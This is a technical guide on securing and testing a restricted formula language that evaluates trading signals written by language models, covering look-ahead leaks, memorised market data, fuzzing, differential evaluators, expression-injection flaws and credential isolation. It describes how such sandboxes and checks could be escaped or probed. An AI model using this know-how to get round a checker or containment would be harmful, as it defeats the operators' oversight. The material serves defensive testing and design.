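The choice of cut days also affects whether a check finds leaks. In Wang's benchmark, a trading agent makes decisions at every fifth close. The benchmark checks for leaks by replaying the model's recorded replies on three copies of the market in which random values replace all prices and headlines after a cut day. Everything the agent sees up to the cut must stay identical. A leak that reaches only one day ahead changes only what the agent sees on the cut day, so the comparison misses it unless the agent makes a decision that day. The check missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 data when the cuts were at fixed points in the period,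 but it caught all 48 planted leaks when the cuts were on decision days. The price tool should therefore compare every row up to and including the cut day, because a one-day leak changes only the last of those rows.

Freqtrade, an open-source program for trading cryptocurrencies, has a command for finding look-ahead bias. According to its documentation, *Lookahead analysis*, this bias is easy to introduce and "very hard to detect" because a backtest calculates all of a strategy's indicators at the start, with access to the whole history. The command runs a chain of backtests on the strategy, counts false entry and exit signals, and lists the indicators at fault. A developer can try it before writing a similar test.

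A failed comparison proves that a program has a leak, but a program can pass and still have one. Fonseca planted 33 leaks to test different methods. A test that compared two runs missed 18 of them, another that processed the data in separate windows missed all 33, and his checker missed none. He designed the set to be difficult, so these results don't measure how often such tests miss leaks in ordinary code.

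The prefix test also misses the error with `lag(earnings, 30)`. Deleting everything after 30 April leaves the row for 31 March, which already contains the unpublished figure, so both runs give the same result. To catch this, the test would have to delete data by publication date. Builders therefore need offsets for fields that become known late and prefix tests for mistakes in the operations. The prefix test only needs to run whenever an operation changes, and on the few programs that a search selects.

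### Errors that arrive with the data

Companies sometimes correct their accounts months after publishing them. If the data supplier overwrites the old figure, a backtest uses the corrected one even for days before the correction was published. Delaying the figure until the original publication date doesn't prevent this. The remedy is to keep every version with its publication date and have the host supply the version that was current on each day. Fonseca's language has an operation for this, and his proof covers it, but only if someone has stored the old versions.

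Share prices can also change retrospectively. In a two-for-one split, each share becomes two shares at half the price. Many suppliers then halve all the earlier prices to avoid showing a false drop, so the stored price for a day in 2015 may depend on a split in 2024. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* examines which signals this affects. The ratio of two prices of the same share is safe, because both change by the same factor. `divide(lag(earnings, 40), close)` is not safe if the supplier leaves earnings as the company reported them, because the 2024 split doubles the signal for every day in 2015. Companies tend to split their shares after a long rise, so an unusually high value in 2015 is a sign of a rise that had not yet happened. This program passes the offset check because `close` has a declared offset of zero, and it passes the prefix test because deleting later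 rows does not undo the adjustment.

A second number for each node can catch the problem. In a simplified form of that paper's rules, a price gets −1, volume gets +1 and any unadjusted value gets 0. Division subtracts the denominator's number from the numerator's, and `returns` always gives 0. The other operations in the price language leave the number unchanged, and the final result's number must be 0. `divide(close, mean(close, 20))` gives −1 − (−1) = 0 and passes. The earnings signal gives 0 − (−1) = 1 and `divide(close, volume)` gives −1 − 1 = −2, so both fail. The rules work only if the supplier adjusts volume in step with prices, and not all suppliers do this for dividends.

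The paper measured the effect on signals that five published methods had found in Chinese share data. The average correlation between these signals and later returns was 0.005 higher on prices with later adjustments than on prices without them. This difference was about 14% of the correlation. For signals that passed the check, the average difference was about −0.001.

The list of companies can also reveal the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's large American companies. An equally weighted portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund, because the list contains companies that stayed large. A program in the price language cannot access or correct the list, so the host has to use the companies an investor could have chosen from on each day, including those that later failed. Xia and colleagues found some reported control for this problem in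 48 of the 80 systems they surveyed.

Publication dates can be wrong. If a company takes 55 days to publish its earnings, an offset of 40 days gives its figures to the program 15 days early. Wang's benchmark assumes a late time when the time is in doubt, so it treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. The price tool can do the same by setting the offset to the longest delay on record, although the signals will then use most companies' figures later than they could. If each figure has a reliable publication date, the host can date the figures by publication and declare an offset of zero.

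### A search that set its test period aside

A program that uses no future data can still do well by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 programs with no predictive value will look significant. If developers score all 1,000 on the test period and keep the best, they have used the test period for training. Checking the programs cannot reveal this, because the mistake is in how the developers chose among them.

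*From Hypotheses to Factors* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for cryptocurrency signals designed to keep programs from reading future data. An agent built on GPT-5.4 proposed an idea about the market and wrote it as a formula in a restricted language. The language provided daily prices, volume, market value and a few derived fields, along with rankings, lags, rolling averages and similar operations. Ordinary code scored each formula. The agent saw the scores and could change what it tried next, but it could not alter the dates, thresholds or trading costs. A log recorded every attempt, including failures.

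The researchers divided the data into three periods. A formula passed or failed based only on its scores from 2020 to 2022. The system could record 2023 results for diagnosis, and the researchers set aside data from 2024 onward for the final test. The scoring code also delayed trades by a day, so a signal from day t led to a purchase on day t + 1 and a sale on day t + 2.

After five rounds, the researchers combined the chosen formulas into one score, with weights based on the training period alone. They simulated buying the fifth of coins with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. In the final test this earned 44.55% a year after a trading cost of 0.05%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.55. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its variability.)

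All of that return came from betting against the lowest-scoring coins, which lost 52.9% a year, because the highest-scoring coins also lost 10.4%. Such bets can be expensive or impossible with small coins. Performance was poor when Huang and colleagues weighted coins by market value, and they conclude that the effect is concentrated in small coins. A separate table gives a return of only 1.6% a year at a trading cost of 0.1%. Returns in that table also vary only about a tenth as much, which a higher cost cannot explain, so the two tables probably measure different things.

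The test period may not have been entirely separate either. According to the method description, the agent chooses the formulas before the final test. But the results section ranks formulas by their performance in that test, then describes combining "the top-performing factors". If that ranking determined which formulas went into the portfolio, the 44.55% partly reflects selection on the test data. The researchers also dropped coins with fewer than 180 days of trading history. If they counted those days over the whole period, the data exclude coins that failed quickly, which no investor could have known to avoid. The abstract gives the test period as 2024–2026, but the data end in December 2025, so the test covers two years.

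The study did not compare the restricted language with free-form code, so it cannot show how many leaks the language prevented. The study's rule that the agent may not change the scoring or the dates would also suit the price tool. The price tool should also record how many different programs a search has tried, since the best of 10,000 needs a much higher score than the best of ten to be convincing. Pan and colleagues' system raises its threshold automatically as the number of candidates grows.

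### What the model remembers

A language model's training data may cover the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between the model's ranking and the actual one was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

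An agent that trades directly can apply this memory to individual shares. The price language allows much less of this, because a program cannot contain a date or a company's name. But the model can still propose kinds of formula that, according to its training data, worked well in those years. Pan and colleagues face the same problem and describe the leakage in their system as "soft, not absent". Leakage probably affects the cryptocurrency study too, since GPT-5.4 dates from 2026 and its training data may well cover much of the test period.

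Hiding names and dates from the model helps somewhat, and Wang's benchmark runs every period with and without them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) presents FinCAD, a method that penalizes remembered information while the model writes. The strength of the penalty depends on the company and the date. FinCAD needs an extra pass through the model for every token, so it suits builders who run their own models.

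Another approach is to test only on data from after the model's training. Pan and colleagues considered a model with training data up to October 2023, but that would have left about 25 months for testing, too few for their purposes. An older model also reasons less well. With a new model, the period after training may be only a few months long. The price tool can extend this period by saving the winning programs unchanged and scoring them on each new day's prices.

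## Testing the language and keeping it safe as it changes

The price tool now has a parser, a checker, an evaluator, five operations, a cost table and rules about dates, and a mistake in any of them can undo the protection of the rest. A reviewer has to decide whether analysts may use the tool. None of the five tests below is enough on its own, and they are listed roughly from quickest to slowest.

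### A table with no gaps

The reviewer starts by listing every construct in the language and looking up how each part of the trusted code handles it.

| Construct | Checker | Evaluator | Cost per stock-day | Availability offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Name in FIELDS | Returns the column | 0 | The declared number |
| Count | Whole number above zero | Returns the number | 0 | None |
| `returns` | Signature | Function | 1 | That of x |
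| `mean`, `std` | Signature | Function | n | That of x |
| `lag` | Signature | Function | 1 | That of x, minus n |
| `divide` | Signature | Function | 1 | The larger of the two |
| Anything else | Rejects | Stops with an error | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |

Software can build this table from the code and report any empty cell. Suppose a developer adds `median` but forgets to define its step count. If the step-count lookup returns zero for a missing entry, `median(close, 1000)` passes any step limit. The lookup should stop with an error instead.

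The last row needs its own tests. If the price tool reuses Python's parser, its checker accepts three of Python's 29 kinds of expression, so the reviewer needs a short program for each of the other 26 to test whether any gets past the checker's last line. Cohen and Fogel, who measured the gap in n8n's list of node types, treat any checker that handles less than 100% of the host language's node types as exposed. That is sound advice for a rewriter that lets unfamiliar nodes through, but the price language handles only about 10% by design.

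A full table shows only that nobody forgot a case. `mean` can have an entry in every column and still average the wrong days.

### Random programs, valid and invalid

Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The price tool needs three sources of them.

| Input | How the test makes it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Valid program | Follows the typed grammar, choosing at random | The checker accepts it, the evaluator returns a column of the right length and leaves its inputs alone, and a second run gives the same values |
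| Nearly valid program | Breaks one rule in a valid program, for example by swapping the arguments of `mean` | The checker rejects it with the right error code |
| Arbitrary text | Strings characters together at random | The checker returns a tree or an error, and never crashes or hangs |

The best-documented example of this practice is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that random testing found 21 bugs. Six of them were found by an easily copied test that prints a syntax tree as text, parses the text and compares the resulting tree with the original.

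Cedar's developers found they needed more than one test generator. Programs with randomly chosen names and types mostly fail at once, so they test little beyond the error handling. One generator therefore produces well-typed rules, and another produces rules that use real names but may contain type errors. The well-typed generator found bugs faster, although the developers had hoped the other would be enough because their fuzzing tool favours inputs that reach new code.

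Even then, 35.5% of the conditions it wrote were just `true` or `false`, although the tests had run every line of the code they targeted. The price language has the same problem. A generator that chooses evenly among the typed grammar's seven forms of Series will write a bare `close` or `volume` two times out of seven. It may also choose windows so long that every result is missing. The reviewer should ask what share of the random programs computed at least one number using at least one operation.

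Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed input, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the nine was a parser crash on a malformed rule, which went undetected even though a separate test fed the parser arbitrary bytes. The middle row of the table matters because random bytes rarely resemble a program closely enough to get far into a parser.

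Coverage, the measure of how much code the tests reach, can also mislead on a larger scale. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux kernel. A widely used kernel fuzzer reached code in eBPF's checker, compiler and runtime but found only a narrow group of runtime faults. *OverrideFuzz* (Qiu, 2026) presents a fuzzer for the Python, Lua and QuickJS interpreters. The fuzzer kept reaching new code in all three but found no new vulnerability in the time allowed. The interpreters may be sound, or the fuzzer may have been looking in the wrong places, and we can't tell which from the coverage figures.

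### What 30,000 clean runs mean

Suppose 30,000 random programs produce no failure. If a fraction p of such programs would fail, the chance of seeing no failure in 30,000 independent draws is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - p)^30000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/30000) = 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000
```

If no test program fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of programs tested. After 30,000 clean runs the bound is about one in 10,000, and at that rate a search that evaluates 10,000 candidates would still hit about one failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, which is practical for a language this small. AWS runs each of Cedar's tests for six hours a day on four virtual processors, and most of them cover millions of inputs a day.

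The bound applies only to programs drawn the same way as the tested ones. If the generator never nests one `divide` inside another, the 30,000 runs provide no evidence about programs that do. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to a fuzzer that chooses each input based on the code that earlier inputs reached. The bound covers only failures that the test can detect, so it excludes errors such as a wrong average that looks plausible.

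The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose programs at random. An error might appear only when one particular window is combined with one particular lag. With 800 possible windows and 2,500 possible lags, there are two million pairs. Even if every one of the 30,000 programs contained a random pair, the test would have about a 1.5% chance of finding the error, whereas an attacker who had read the code could trigger it with a single program.

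### A second, simpler evaluator

To catch plausible wrong answers, the test needs the right answers to compare them with. A second evaluator can supply them if its developers write it for simplicity and ignore speed. This one computes a single day at a time:

```
value(node, t):                     # days count from 0
    if t < 0:              return missing
    if node is a Field:    return columns[node.name][t]
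    returns(x):            value(x, t) / value(x, t-1) - 1
    mean(x, n):            average of value(x, t-n+1) ... value(x, t)
    std(x, n):             sample standard deviation of the same values
    lag(x, n):             value(x, t-n)
    divide(x, y):          value(x, t) / value(y, t)
```

The language's usual rules for missing values apply. The code is slow because a 20-day average of a 20-day average requires 400 price lookups for each day, but 60-day histories are long enough for most tests.

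The main evaluator works on whole columns, so the two evaluators are unlikely to share a mistake such as a shift that wraps values from one end of a column to the other. They also must not share code. For example, NumPy's standard deviation divides by n by default, while pandas' divides by n − 1. If the language specifies n − 1 and both evaluators call NumPy with its default setting, both will return the same wrong number.

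Comparisons of this kind found ten of Cedar's 21 bugs. The parts that evaluate rules and decide requests take 897 lines in the reference version, which is written in the proof language Lean, and 4,877 in the production code. One difference exposed a bug in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the developers then replaced with their own code. Another arose because the two versions measured the length of a text differently. Nobody had specified which was right, and the developers dropped the feature. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that AWS now runs daily tests comparing a newer service for analysing Cedar rules with a Lean version.

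When two evaluators disagree, either may be wrong. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes using a fuzzer to compare seven new versions of a package for recorded signals with the original C programs. If only some of the new versions differed from the original, the error was in the new code. If all seven agreed with each other but not with the original, the C code was wrong, for example because it read memory it had already freed. The developers turned every difference into a permanent test case.

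Most differences found in a large fuzzing run are not bugs worth fixing, and according to *SmartOracle* (2026), sorting them by hand is the main bottleneck. In the price tool, rounding will cause most of the differences. The comparison can allow a relative difference of, say, one part in a billion, while still requiring both evaluators to mark the same days as missing. A divisor very close to the near-zero threshold may fall on different sides of it in the two evaluators, so the test can skip those days and report how many it skipped.

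Fuzzing is useful even when a checker has been formally proved sound. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for eBPF programs and a mathematical proof that the checker is sound. Fuzzing tests the assumptions behind that proof, such as how the compiled code behaves. The same fuzzing found five bugs in an older, unproved checker, including two that no other method found. Inputs as small as 180 bytes could crash that checker, so a length limit like the price tool's 500 characters would not have blocked them.

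The reviewer can also check whether the tests catch errors. *Heimdall* (2026) translates old eBPF programs into Rust and checks that both versions behave alike. To test the checker, the developers altered programs in one place, confirmed that the behaviour had changed, and looked at whether the checker detected the change. It detected all 119 changes, which by the formula above still allows a miss rate of up to 2.5%. For the price tool, a developer can plant errors in a copy of the main evaluator, such as a window that starts a day late, and see whether the comparison finds them. No comparison will find an error that is in both evaluators because their developers misread the definition in the same way, for example if both think that a lag counts calendar days.

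### Extreme sizes and special numbers

Random tests seldom land on the edge of a limit, so somebody has to write those cases by hand. The checker should accept 500 characters and reject 501, and do the same for 12 and 13 levels, 64 and 65 nodes, and costs of 800 and 801. With 2,500 days of prices, `lag(close, 2499)` should give one value and `lag(close, 2500)` none. The tests should also cover a one-day history, a history with no prices and a price that never changes.

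Computers store fractions in a format with two special values, infinity and not-a-number (NaN), which results from calculations such as infinity minus infinity. The price language can't produce infinity from ordinary data. If `returns` and `divide` both reject divisors within 10⁻¹² of zero, each enlarges a number at most about 10¹² times. Eleven nested divisions of a volume of 10¹² then give at most about 10¹⁴⁴, well below the format's maximum of about 10³⁰⁸. Raising the limit on levels to 30 would remove this margin, and a developer who raised it would probably overlook the risk of infinity.

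Infinity can still arrive in the data if the supplier's software has divided by zero. The standard deviation of a window containing it is NaN. If `divide` only checks whether its divisor is smaller than 10⁻¹², the division goes ahead and returns NaN, because every such comparison with NaN is false. A sort that relies on comparisons can then put other shares in the wrong order too. `divide` should continue only if the divisor is finite and at least 10⁻¹² in absolute value, and `run` should reject infinite inputs.

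Special values also make some algebraic simplifications incorrect. A developer might speed up programs by replacing any value times zero with zero. Bai and Bian tested that rule on data containing infinity and NaN, and it changed the result in 611 of 1,680 cases. In the price language, replacing `divide(close, close)` with 1 would produce a 1 even on days when the price is missing.

### Reading every operation

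The slowest test is for a person to read the code of each operation, including the library function it calls. Evidence from eBPF gives some reason to spend time on this code. Chen and colleagues collected about 2,800 records of eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025 and found that most were in the runtime, where accepted programs handle real data and call kernel functions, rather than in the checker or compiler. The price tool's operations also run after the checker has finished. The proportions won't be the same for the price language, since many of the runtime flaws involve several programs using the same object at once, which the price language rules out. The records also reflect where people and fuzzers looked.

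For each operation, the reviewer should be able to answer these questions from the code:

- Does it write to its input columns, or return one of them without copying it?
- Does it use anything besides its arguments, such as a file, a clock or a shared variable?
- Does any text reach a function that might interpret it?
- Do its cost and its date rule match what the code does?

A review can find the error that occurs only with one window and one lag, which random testing would almost certainly miss. But a review depends on the reviewer's attention and is out of date as soon as someone changes the code.

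### Faults between components

Some faults appear only when two correct components work together. Suppose the price tool produces reports from templates, in which a formula between double braces gives a number. The host inserts the name an analyst gave to a signal, and a report engine then evaluates every formula between double braces in the resulting text, including any in the name. A reviewer who examined each component separately would approve both, because each is harmless on its own.

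INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw of this kind in n8n's forms. The flaw let outsiders without an account have their own expressions evaluated. One evaluation must never parse text returned by another as a program. In the report example, the engine can parse the template first and then insert the name as plain text. Cohen and Fogel call the wider pattern "trust laundering", in which each component treats its input as trustworthy because it came from the previous component. To find such flaws, a reviewer can trace one piece of outside text through the whole system and note every place where software parses it.

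Error messages are another such path. The reviewer can put recognisable fake secrets in the host's settings, file names and database password, run every invalid program, force a few internal errors, and search the replies for the fakes. This finds only leaks that preserve the text of the secret. Reducing every message to "invalid program" would be safer, but it would make rejected programs harder to repair. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gave a language model one attempt to repair each of 75 rejected programs. The model repaired 22 without extra help and 38 when a tool also pointed out where each program had gone wrong. The price tool's errors already show where a program went wrong.

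The process that runs the evaluator should not hold credentials. The reviewer can check this by listing the running process's environment variables, open files and network connections. If someone later finds a way to escape the restricted language, the operators should replace every credential that the process could have read, without waiting for evidence of theft.

### Changing the language

Each new operation enlarges the attack surface and can combine with existing operations in untested ways. Torlak reports that adding dates and durations, with 15 functions, to Cedar's reference version and its proofs took 26 working days, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous. Extending the tools that analyse Cedar rules took another 8. For a smaller feature, the same two tasks took one day and four days. These figures exclude the production code. An operation in the price language needs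 far less work, but its signature, cost, date rule, second implementation and tests should still be added in the same change.

An operation's behavior can also change when nobody edits it. A new version of a numerical library may treat missing values differently or change a default, which changes the results of every program that uses the operation. Developers should pin the exact version of each library and treat an update as a change to the language. Before accepting an update, they can rerun all the tests and a few hundred saved programs on old data, then investigate any differences. Disselkoen and colleagues found such a set of saved inputs valuable for new features as well, because it caught tricky bugs before the daily fuzzing run would have.

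Saved results go stale if an operation's code changes without a new version number. Bai and Bian acknowledge this weakness in QBX, whose cache identifies each operation by its declared version rather than its code. If a developer corrects `std` to divide by n − 1 instead of n but forgets to change the version, the cached values for a 20-day window remain about 2.5% too low. The running example divides by `std`, so shares still using cached results score about 2.6% too high compared with shares the tool has recomputed. Adding a hash of the whole build, including all its libraries, to the cache key prevents this. The cache then empties more often than necessary, but the tool is fast enough that recomputing the results takes little time.

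### What to log for each program

When a result looks wrong, the developers need to know exactly what ran. A record for the running example might look like this:

```
{"text": "divide(mean(returns(close), 5), std(returns(close), 20))",
 "tree": ["divide", ["mean", ["returns", "close"], 5],
                    ["std", ["returns", "close"], 20]],
 "versions": {"language": 7, "build": "c41e09", "data": "2026-10-06"},
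 "verdict": "accepted",
 "cost": 28}
```

The text shows what the model wrote and the tree shows what the evaluator received, so a difference between them suggests a fault in the parser or checker. Rejected programs are worth recording too, with the error code as the verdict, because repeated failed attempts at attribute access may be a model's habit or may be someone probing the checker. For a search, Bai and Bian's records also include how the data was divided into periods, the measure of success, the selection rule and the source of the proposal, so that the trials behind a winning signal can be counted.

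The text in the log is still untrusted. A log viewer that treats it as part of a web page or a template would evaluate it a second time.

### Acceptance checklist

1. Every construct has an entry for the checker, evaluator, cost and date rule, and the build fails if one is missing.
2. The checker rejects an example of every construct that the parser can produce and the language lacks.
3. The evaluator accepts only checked trees, and no component parses another's output as a program.
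4. Random valid, nearly valid and arbitrary inputs leave no unexplained failure, and the test report gives their number and how the generator chose them.
5. An independent second evaluator agrees with the main one, and the comparison catches errors that developers plant.
6. Handwritten tests cover both sides of every limit, as well as missing, infinite and NaN values.
7. A named person has read the current code of every operation and its library calls, and has run prefix tests on it.
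8. The evaluator's process holds no credentials, and planted secrets never appear in an error message.
9. Any change to an operation or a library produces a new version, a fresh cache and a full run of the tests.
10. The log contains the text, tree, versions, verdict and cost of every program, including rejected ones.
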